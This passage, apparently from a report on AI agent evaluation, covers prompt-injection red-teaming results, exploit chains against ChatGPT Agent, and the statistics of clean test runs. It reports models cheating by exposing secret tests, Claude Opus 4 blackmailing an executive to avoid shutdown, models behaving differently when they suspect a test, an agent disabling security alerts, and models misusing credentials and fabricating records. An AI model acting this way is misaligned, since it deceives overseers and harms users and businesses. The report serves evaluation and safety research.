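All three figures describe the same month. The 100% figure means that none of the models was immune to any of the violations. The 12.7% rate is useful for comparing models or types of attack. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. But the 12.7% rate doesn't predict how often violations would occur in an office, where most emails don't come from a skilled attacker competing for a prize.

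Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. A single attempt caused violations on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. The figure approached 100% for most models within ten attempts.

A follow-up competition focused on hidden instructions and also required that the agent's final reply not reveal what had happened. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 on 13 of 37 behaviours and against Gemini on all 37.

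Participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were to a single-turn attack. Attackers who could adapt over several turns might do better, but the competition didn't test that.

The results also show how much a search can depend on a few people. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked, with little change, across several scenarios and models. One participant supplied every example of the largest family, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Without that person, the other 463 participants might have missed it.

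### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent

The competitions used simulated tools, but in July 2025 CAISI red-teamed a released product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and visit websites for a user. CAISI had received early access to learn how the system worked.

CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to. CAISI at first thought other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. After more analysis, the team combined them with an agent hijacking attack into an exploit chain, a series of weaknesses that each get the attacker one step further. The chain succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within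 one business day.

An evaluator who ran out of time after the first stage would have reported, in good faith, two flaws with no practical consequence. The result also depended on people who understood both conventional software security and language models, because neither a software weakness nor a model weakness was enough alone.

The 50% figure measures how often one finished attack worked, not how likely an ordinary session is to go wrong or how hard the chain was to discover. The details come from OpenAI, although NIST, CAISI's parent agency, confirms that CAISI found security issues in the company's systems.

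### A newsroom and a vending machine

In November 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs ran a later version of their office shop experiment at the Wall Street Journal. The agent, called Claudius, had the same duties as in the office. Joanna Stern, the journalist who looked after the machine, described the three-week experiment in an article that To Vima republished.

The first version of the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and followed its rules while only a few people could talk to it. After nearly 70 journalists joined, one reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it to announce that everything would be free for a day. A colleague then got it to stop charging altogether. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave both away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

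After a week, Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a second version, with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and another agent acting as Claudius's chief executive. The new version refused discounts and special requests for a while. Then the same reporter convinced both agents that the chief executive had lost its powers, and everything was free again.

Like the office shop, this was a single run with playful customers, so it gives no useful failure rate. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the trial, said the model had fewer guardrails than the one Anthropic's customers use. The journalists did prove that determined colleagues with no special access could take over both versions.

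The second version was also an accidental retest. Its refusals showed that the changes had an effect, although the new model and the new overseer were introduced together, so it is impossible to say which one helped. But neither agent could reliably tell who had authority over the business, so the underlying weakness remained. A reviewer who tried only the first week's tricks might have concluded that the problem was solved.

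### Results from 2026

Developers now publish prompt injection results in their system cards, and some of the attacks come from outsiders. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic used a benchmark built with Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI. According to TechFeed, it has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating graphical software. It replaced the benchmark from the 2025 competition, on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score.

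| | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

This is a real improvement on the previous model. However, the 2.0% can't be compared directly with the 33.6% that Opus 4.5 recorded for ten attempts in late 2025, because the two tests used different attacks.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlights another result in the same system card, that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. How strongly this suggests the model is secure depends on who attacked it and in what setting. VentureBeat reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical environment without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Even with safeguards,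 it was 57.1%.

OpenAI's figures show that GPT-5.6 Sol fails more often against hidden attacks than direct ones, the same pattern seen in the 2025 competition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for instructions hidden in content.

In December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing its own comparison of models. It pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings, unlike in its private work for AI developers (Gray Swan, 2026). iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The figure was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and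 run.

Claims about who has successfully attacked which models deserve some suspicion. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, describes itself as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5% figure.

Attackers who work by email have always relied on volume, so a success rate of 2% within 15 attempts could be useful to them even if it sounds low to a single company. If that rate carried over to real inboxes, someone who sent 15 hostile emails to the agents at each of 10,000 companies would break into about 200 of them. The real rate may well be higher or lower.

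### Repairing the case or the class

Sceptics of red-teaming say that developers fix the reported cases and leave the class of failure open. The newsroom trial fits that description, and in a way OpenAI's view of prompt injection does too. The company, which compared prompt injection to scams on the web, said in December 2025 that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*.

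Some ways of checking a repair can't answer this objection. A regression test, for example, reruns the old attacks to make sure they still fail. This is necessary because later changes can reintroduce an old vulnerability, but a developer could pass the test by blocking only those attacks.

Automated attackers have a similar limitation when the developer also trains against them. OpenAI built a red-teaming model, GPT-Red, and trained GPT-5.6 to resist its attacks. The 0.05% failure rate for direct attacks was also measured with GPT-Red, so it mostly shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist that attacker. Anthropic tested improved safeguards for its browser agent with an internal attacker that combined techniques already known to work. The attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 fell from 7.6% with the old safeguards to 1.4% with the new ones. This is good evidence that the new safeguards help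 against known techniques, but weaker evidence that they help against new techniques.

Retesting with new attackers can work better. In the invented example below, a red team breaks the refund agent and the developer repairs it. A second team, which hasn't seen the first team's attacks, then develops its own against both the original and the repaired version.

| | Before the repair | After, if the developer blocked only the reported cases | After, if the repair reached the wider weakness |
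|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacks | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| Fresh team's attacks | 30% | 28% | 5% |

Both kinds of repair give the same result against the original attacks, and only the second row shows the difference between them. The fresh team has to attack the old version too, because otherwise a low rate after the repair might only mean that this team was weaker than the first. It also needs the same time and access for both versions.

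Attacks developed against other models are a poor substitute for attacks developed against the model being tested. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks across models, those that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model can therefore look almost perfectly secure when tested with a large library of attacks that have only worked on weak models.

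Some retesting of this kind already happens. Gray Swan now holds its competition repeatedly, with new scenarios and current models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026 and describes a three-week bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. Gray Swan also keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that developers can't train on them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combined regression tests with new rounds of attacks from its latest internal red-teaming models. This is better than regression tests alone, but the developer still chooses the attacker.

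UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards is an example of successful retesting. From May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked them again. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI's repairs ranged from changes to the product to further training of the filters. Near the end, UK AISI could still find attacks that got past the whole system, but by then they required sophisticated techniques. Developing them also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack worked.

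Rising effort of that kind is the best evidence red-teaming can provide that a repair went beyond the reported cases. The follow-up competition didn't show this pattern, as successes against every model kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. There is no comparable evidence for or against the ChatGPT Agent repairs. OpenAI fixed the two vulnerabilities within a day but doesn't report that CAISI attacked the repaired product again.

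## Whether test results hold in real use

Suppose the developer fixes the refund agent and a new red team fails to break it. An evaluator then gives it 300 ordinary refund requests, and it never pays without approval. Many shops buy the agent and together run it 100,000 times a day. How many unapproved payments should they expect?

### What a clean test rules out

If an agent fails in a share p of runs, the probability that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 runs, this is about 5%. The probability is even lower for an agent with a higher failure rate, so an evaluator who sees no failures in 300 runs can say, with the usual 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 1%. The upper bound after n runs without a failure is close to 3/n unless n is very small, which statisticians call the rule of three. It follows from setting (1 − p)^n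 equal to 0.05 and solving for p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

A test of 300 clean runs can't exclude a 1% rate of unapproved payments, which would mean about 1,000 a day, though the true rate may be far lower or even zero. Lowering the bound to one a day would take 300,000 clean runs, which would cost $1.2 million at the roughly $4 per task that Xu and colleagues paid.

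How the evaluator spreads the runs also matters. Under the earlier plan, the evaluator runs eight versions of the refund eight times each. If all 64 runs come out clean, the bound on the average failure rate is just under 5%, but the bound for any single version is about 31%, because it has only eight runs. An agent that mishandled one kind of timeout a quarter of the time would still have a 10% chance of passing all eight runs of that version.

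A 0% failure rate means little without the number of runs. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases. The true rate could still be as high as about 3% if OpenAI tested 100 cases, or about 0.03% if it tested 10,000.

### When real cases differ from test cases

The 3/n bound covers only the conditions the evaluator sampled. Real refunds will involve some conditions the tests left out, and common cases may occur in different proportions than in the tests.

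Statisticians can express the difference as a single number, the total variation distance. Pick any group of situations, such as refunds above $500, and compare its share of the tests with its share of real use. The total variation distance, d, is the largest gap that any choice of group can produce. It is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. It limits how much worse the agent can do in real use:

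failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in tests + d

This is because replacing a share d of the test cases would turn the test mix into the real mix. In the worst case, the agent handled every removed case correctly and fails every replacement.

Suppose that in 5% of real refunds the customer paid with two cards, which no test case included, and that the other 95% match the tests exactly. The distance is then 5%. If the agent fails in 1% of tests, its failure rate in real use could be just under 6%, or almost 6,000 bad payments a day. Running the same tests three million times wouldn't reduce that distance.

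This is a worst case, since a competent agent will handle many unfamiliar refunds correctly. Nobody can calculate the full distance, because that would require listing everything customers will do next year. But an evaluator can compare the tests with a shop's past records on features such as amount, language and payment method. Each gap gives a minimum for d, and a large gap shows where the tests need more cases.

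### The same runs scored three ways

Both bounds start from a count of failures, and the right way to count isn't always obvious. METR had this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks.

METR reports its results as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long the model can keep running. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tasks. In some, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the task's secret tests, and in another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up, and it calculated the horizon in three ways.

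| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; outside the range METR considers reliable |

A hypothetical example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose that in ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, a model solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first treatment and within it under the other two. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a model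 this capable, and this is why the interval around 71 hours is so wide.

The standard treatment is closest to what an employer cares about, because a task that the model faked still needs to be done. It may understate the model's skill, though, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this judgment on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

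METR believes that the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could get a different time horizon using the same tasks and scoring rule.

### An agent that recognises the test

A test of an agent that handles refunds can differ from real use in ways unrelated to refunds, such as customers with oddly tidy names or a bank that responds a little too fast. These details affect the result only if the agent uses them to work out that it is in a test and then behaves differently.

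Suppose an agent makes an unapproved payment in 1% of the runs it classifies as real use, and in none of the runs it classifies as tests. It classifies 80% of real runs and 10% of test runs as real use.

| | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs the agent takes for real | 10% | 80% |
| Failure rate in those runs | 1% | 1% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The agent is eight times as likely to fail in real use as in a test. At 100,000 runs a day, the shops would see about 800 unapproved payments, instead of the 100 they would expect from the true test rate.

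The chance that all 300 test runs come out clean is 0.999^300, or 74%. If the agent couldn't distinguish the tests from real use, it would fail in 0.8% of them too, and the chance of a clean result would fall to 9%. A perfectly safe agent would always produce a clean result. A clean result is therefore about 11 times as likely from the safe agent as from this one if the tests are indistinguishable from real use, but only about 1.35 times as likely if this agent can recognise them. In the second case, the evaluator learns very little from a clean result.

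More runs of the same test wouldn't solve the problem. An evaluator with a million runs would measure the 0.1% very precisely but still be wrong about real use by a factor of eight.

The agent's ability to recognise tests also puts a minimum on the total variation distance. The agent believes 80% of real runs are real but only 10% of test runs are, so the distance is at least 70 percentage points. A distance that large makes the bound from the previous example almost useless.

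### How well models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues' *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025) reports the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. Nine leading models classified 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as one or the other. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

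Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with 12 models and more recent tests. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest within its family. They also found that every model they asked tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, so the choice of transcripts can change how models rank. Small differences between models are therefore less reliable than the general finding.

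*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) objects to asking models directly whether a transcript comes from a test, because a model that can sort transcripts when asked may process a refund without ever considering whether it is being tested. Evaluators therefore also search a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for remarks such as "this looks like a test". This measure, usually called verbalised awareness, misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down.

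Verbalised awareness can increase during training without anyone intending it. OpenAI examined a stage of o3's training that was meant to improve skills and included no alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Over that stage, the rate of verbalised awareness on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI treats this as part of a broader habit called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Such reasoning can help a model earn reward in many kinds of task, which may be why training encourages it.

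Filtering the training data may not stop models from becoming more aware that they are being tested. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a short training run in which Apollo Research and OpenAI removed every example that showed this awareness, and the rate of awareness still went up.

The rates have both risen and fallen since then. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples and reasoned about grading in 48%. According to Forkast, Apollo measured alignment-test awareness at 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

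If a model mentions tests less often, it could be recognising fewer of them or just writing less about them. OpenAI had the same difficulty with o3. In a test that tempts a model to falsify logs, metagaming (reasoning about the grader) fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of the skills training and release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader. OpenAI said it couldn't yet tell which.

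The problem became serious enough with GPT-6 Astra to undermine Apollo's tests. Transformer reports that Astra verbalised much more awareness of being tested than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it generally writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of this awareness.

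Other developers report similar results. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalised awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5's awareness is significant and "not always verbalized". In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reports that Google's model of that name also shows much higher awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model had verbalised awareness so often.

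### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In the worked example, the agent never failed when it thought it was being tested. Real models are less consistent, and researchers disagree about how much recognizing a test affects their behavior.

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave each model control of a fictional company's email, where it could learn that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it decided the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it decided the situation was a test. Because the runs were grouped by the model's own decision, the gap may not be due to that decision alone. Whatever led the model to decide that the situation was real may also have made blackmail more likely.

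Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested avoid this problem. Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's written reasoning and found that covert misbehaviour increased when they removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted such remarks. Hobbhahn describes the effect as statistically clear but incomplete, perhaps because the model retains some awareness of the test after the visible remarks are deleted.

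Anthropic has used a technique called steering to suppress the patterns of activity inside a model that are associated with awareness of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this made misaligned actions more likely in some cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful instructions from the system's operator, but little effect on other tests, according to the system card as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Alternatively, it suggested, checking for a test may be part of how the model recognises a suspicious request, in which case it would do the same with a real criminal.

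Other evidence suggests that the effect is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap above 1% in their compliance with harmful requests, and another in which verbalised awareness had limited effect on behaviour. Apollo at first found that GPT-5 misbehaved less in tests when it verbalised awareness, but after closer analysis attributed this to differences between the test scenarios. Some scenarios produced a lot of awareness and little misconduct, but within any one scenario the two weren't related. Anthropic likewise describes the effects in Sonnet 5 as modest so far.

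Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real cases from OpenAI's Codex logs. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Statements about being tested appeared in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

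The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they recognized that they were being tested. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, compared with 22.8% of runs in which they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection. The gap makes sense because a model on guard against planted instructions has a reason to ignore a warning in its working material. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly and that six models are a small sample.

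The size and even the direction of the effect thus vary from test to test, so an evaluator can't correct a failure rate of 0.1% by multiplying it by eight or any other fixed number. In UK AISI's simulation, for instance, Astra may have attacked more freely because it suspected that nothing was real, or held back because it suspected that someone was watching.

In interpreting its GPT-5.6 Sol results, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model had cheated openly and that OpenAI had noticed, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR said it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

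### Tests built from real usage

Making tests more realistic, with the kind of company data and tools described under "What makes a test resemble real work", helps, but the environment also has to seem plausible to the model, whose information about the world may be out of date. Hobbhahn describes a scenario about a successor to OpenAI's o4-mini that failed because the model rejected the premise that o4 or o5 existed. Apollo had to rewrite the scenario to fit the model's incorrect information. OpenAI now warns that the next generation of models may recognize a test that the current one takes for real.

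OpenAI has built tests from real conversations, a method it calls deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. They had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about what a tool had done. The team used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies as a forecast, which it could compare with the real rate after release.

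The method largely removes the signs that a model is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, depending on the type. It gave the same label to 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. The conventional tests often contained obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py.

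The forecasts were useful, but not as good as those figures might suggest. Among the types of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got 7 of 13 right. The simulation was also compared with a much simpler method, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 types but showed no advantage on average, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed. When rates did change substantially, which is when a buyer most needs a forecast, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 comparisons.

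The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation's software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error for any type of behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5.

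There is less evidence on whether test results hold for workplace agents. The main study excluded business accounts, Codex and conversations with file attachments, and it simulated only one reply at a time. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls that depend on earlier results, and an unreleased model can't safely repeat them on live systems.

Williams and colleagues tried a partial solution on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. A second model simulated the tools. It had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and a read-only connection to network services. A third model then compared real and simulated sessions side by side. Without the extra material, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. A more capable model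 might still notice inconsistencies that this one missed, and OpenAI acknowledges that such inconsistencies can change a model's behaviour even in simulations based on real conversations.

Simulations based on past conversations can easily miss very rare disasters. The team set its threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, which is also the upper bound the rule of three gives when 100,000 conversations contain no misbehaviour. A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also can't contain situations that arise only because a new model can do more. For some dangerous tasks, there may be no real usage on which to model a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which uses the institute's own coding sessions as its comparison, notes that a model could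 reasonably suspect it is being tested just because nobody would yet give it such a task.

Williams and colleagues also tested how well outside evaluators could do without such records by repeating their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the forecasts correctly picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time. This is better than guessing and cheap enough for a university to try. But WildChat consists of chats, so it offers little help to someone testing a refund agent.

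An easier step is to report how much a test looks like a test. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* compares how often the model says it is being tested in safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak test. Reflection warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, so a low rate doesn't prove that a test is sound, although a high one is a reason to distrust it.

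### Monitoring after release

Once customers are using an agent, an evaluator can measure its behaviour directly. If a shop picks 300 of last month's refunds at random, checks them against the finance team's approvals and finds no violations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on that month's violation rate. The sample comes from real use, so the shop doesn't need to add a distance for unrealistic tests. It would have to add one to apply the result to next month, when customers, software or the agent itself may have changed.

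Refunds are easy to check because a ledger records them. Other failures are harder to find in a large volume of ordinary work, so developers use models to search for them. OpenAI looks for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsens and checks whether the model did something wrong. These conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. The search will tend to miss failures that leave the user content, such as when a clerk thanks the agent for a refund it secretly paid twice.

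Monitoring can also fail because of the agent it watches, even without malice. Infobae describes a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the office chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and turned off the alerts. A different problem would arise if a model stopped behaving well whenever it concluded that nobody was keeping logs. OpenAI has found metagaming in real use, though only in about 0.01% of the internal Codex conversations it sampled and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in real use.

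Monitoring's greatest drawback is that it finds failures only after they happen. This may be acceptable for a duplicate refund of $640 that the shop can recover, but not for a customer database that has already been sent outside the company. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines monitoring with fixed tests and adversarial audits, in which other agents search for failures. According to Infobae, the audits have found models using credentials that weren't theirs and fabricating records without telling the user.

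The most direct way to check whether a developer's tests work is to compare their predictions with what happens after release, and so far developers have mostly done this themselves. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward.

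## What evaluators need to see

Transluce can study OpenAI's alignment tests only because OpenAI agreed to show them. A customer with an ordinary account couldn't find out by questioning ChatGPT which tests the company had run, which ones the model had failed, or what anyone did about the failures. For many safety claims, the evidence exists but the developer decides who sees it.

### Five levels of access

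With the least access, evaluators use the same public interface as any customer. They can send the refund agent thousands of requests and observe its responses. This tests the finished product that shops depend on, so it is a fair way to check a claim that customers can't talk the agent into an unapproved refund. If the agent refuses, however, evaluators can't tell whether the model declined the request or a filter blocked it first, which matters to a shop that uses the same model with a different filter.

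If the developer provides the model without its filters, evaluators can see whether it refuses on its own. Reading the model's reasoning also lets them see whether it refuses because of the finance team's rule or because it suspects a test. Anthropic had only part of this access in its 2025 exercise with OpenAI. Even evaluators with full access can't be sure whether training removed an ability, such as forging a convincing invoice, or only taught the model not to show it.

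Evaluators need the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds. They can then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, on a handful of forged invoices to see whether a missing skill comes back. Checkpoints saved earlier in training can show when a fault appeared, and the training data may show what encouraged it. The weights, checkpoints and training data don't show what copies of the agent have been doing on the developer's own computers.

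The evidence evaluators need is in internal documents, logs and incident reports. A developer's staff often use a model before anyone else does, and METR has argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous at that stage. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information than earlier outside evaluations had involved. METR needed more than access to a public chatbot to conclude that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust.

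Documents also let evaluators check a developer's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about use of the model, which METR thought was weak evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic's conclusion may still have been correct, but a reader who saw only the conclusion couldn't have judged the survey behind it.

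When nobody has written up an incident, evaluators learn about it from staff, staff messages, and records of how the company made its decisions. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic pilot risk report, METR used existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Evaluators can also use interviews to correct documents, for instance when an engineer mentions that a team stopped logging a certain kind of error in March.

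The table applies this to claims that the refund agent's developer might make. "Check" means that the evaluators could find evidence against the claim if it were false. A log search that turns up nothing is limited in the same way as 300 clean refunds.

| What evaluators can see | A claim they can check | A claim they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Customers can't talk the agent into an unapproved refund | The model would refuse even without the filter |
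| Model without filters, with its reasoning | The model would refuse even without the filter | Training removed the model's ability to forge invoices |
| Weights, checkpoints and training data | Training removed the model's ability to forge invoices | No agent has tried to avoid monitoring during internal use |
| Internal documents, logs and incidents | No agent has tried to avoid monitoring during internal use | The company recorded every serious incident |
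| Staff, messages and decisions | The company recorded every serious incident | The agent will be as safe after next year's update |

Even evaluators who see everything an employee sees are limited to what the company knows or could find out. Real arrangements are also less orderly than the table. For example, an evaluator can interview staff without having access to the model's weights, and access to the weights doesn't guarantee any knowledge of incidents.

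### Why querying a model is not enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for giving auditors more than the public interface. They define black-box access as the ability to send a system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets auditors examine and fine-tune the whole model, and grey-box access covers the partial arrangements in between. "Outside-the-box" access provides information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as its documentation, training data and internal test results. At the time, they knew of no outside audit of a leading private model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documentation.

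AI models have far too many possible inputs for auditors to try them all. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they will miss failures that only an unusual input triggers. Suppose someone tampered with the refund agent's training data so that the agent pays any customer whose message contains a particular code of 12 letters and digits. There are nearly five billion billion such codes, so auditors who don't know the right one will almost certainly never find it by chance, but they could look for it in the training data if they had access.

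Access to the model's internals also makes attacks more efficient. A red-teamer at the public interface rewords a message, sees whether it works and tries again. With white-box access, a program can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output and use that to choose the next attempt. This is harder with text than with images, because there is nothing halfway between two words. Even so, Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both now long out of date, came from white-box methods. Researchers developed the attacks on openly available models and then found that they also worked on the private ones.

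White-box access, which lets auditors examine a model's internals, can help them show that a model doesn't do something. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Auditors who want to know whether a model panders to users' politics can collect answers that look even-handed, but they can't test every question. With white-box access, they could also train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If the classifier failed, this would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers, because it doesn't seem to have the information it would need to do so. But a classifier can also fail because it is a poor one, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

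Outside-the-box information mostly helps auditors choose what to test. If they know the developer has already tested the model on 5,000 invoices in English, they can spend their time on other languages. The information also helps them trace a fault to a decision and see how the developer responded when its own tests went badly.

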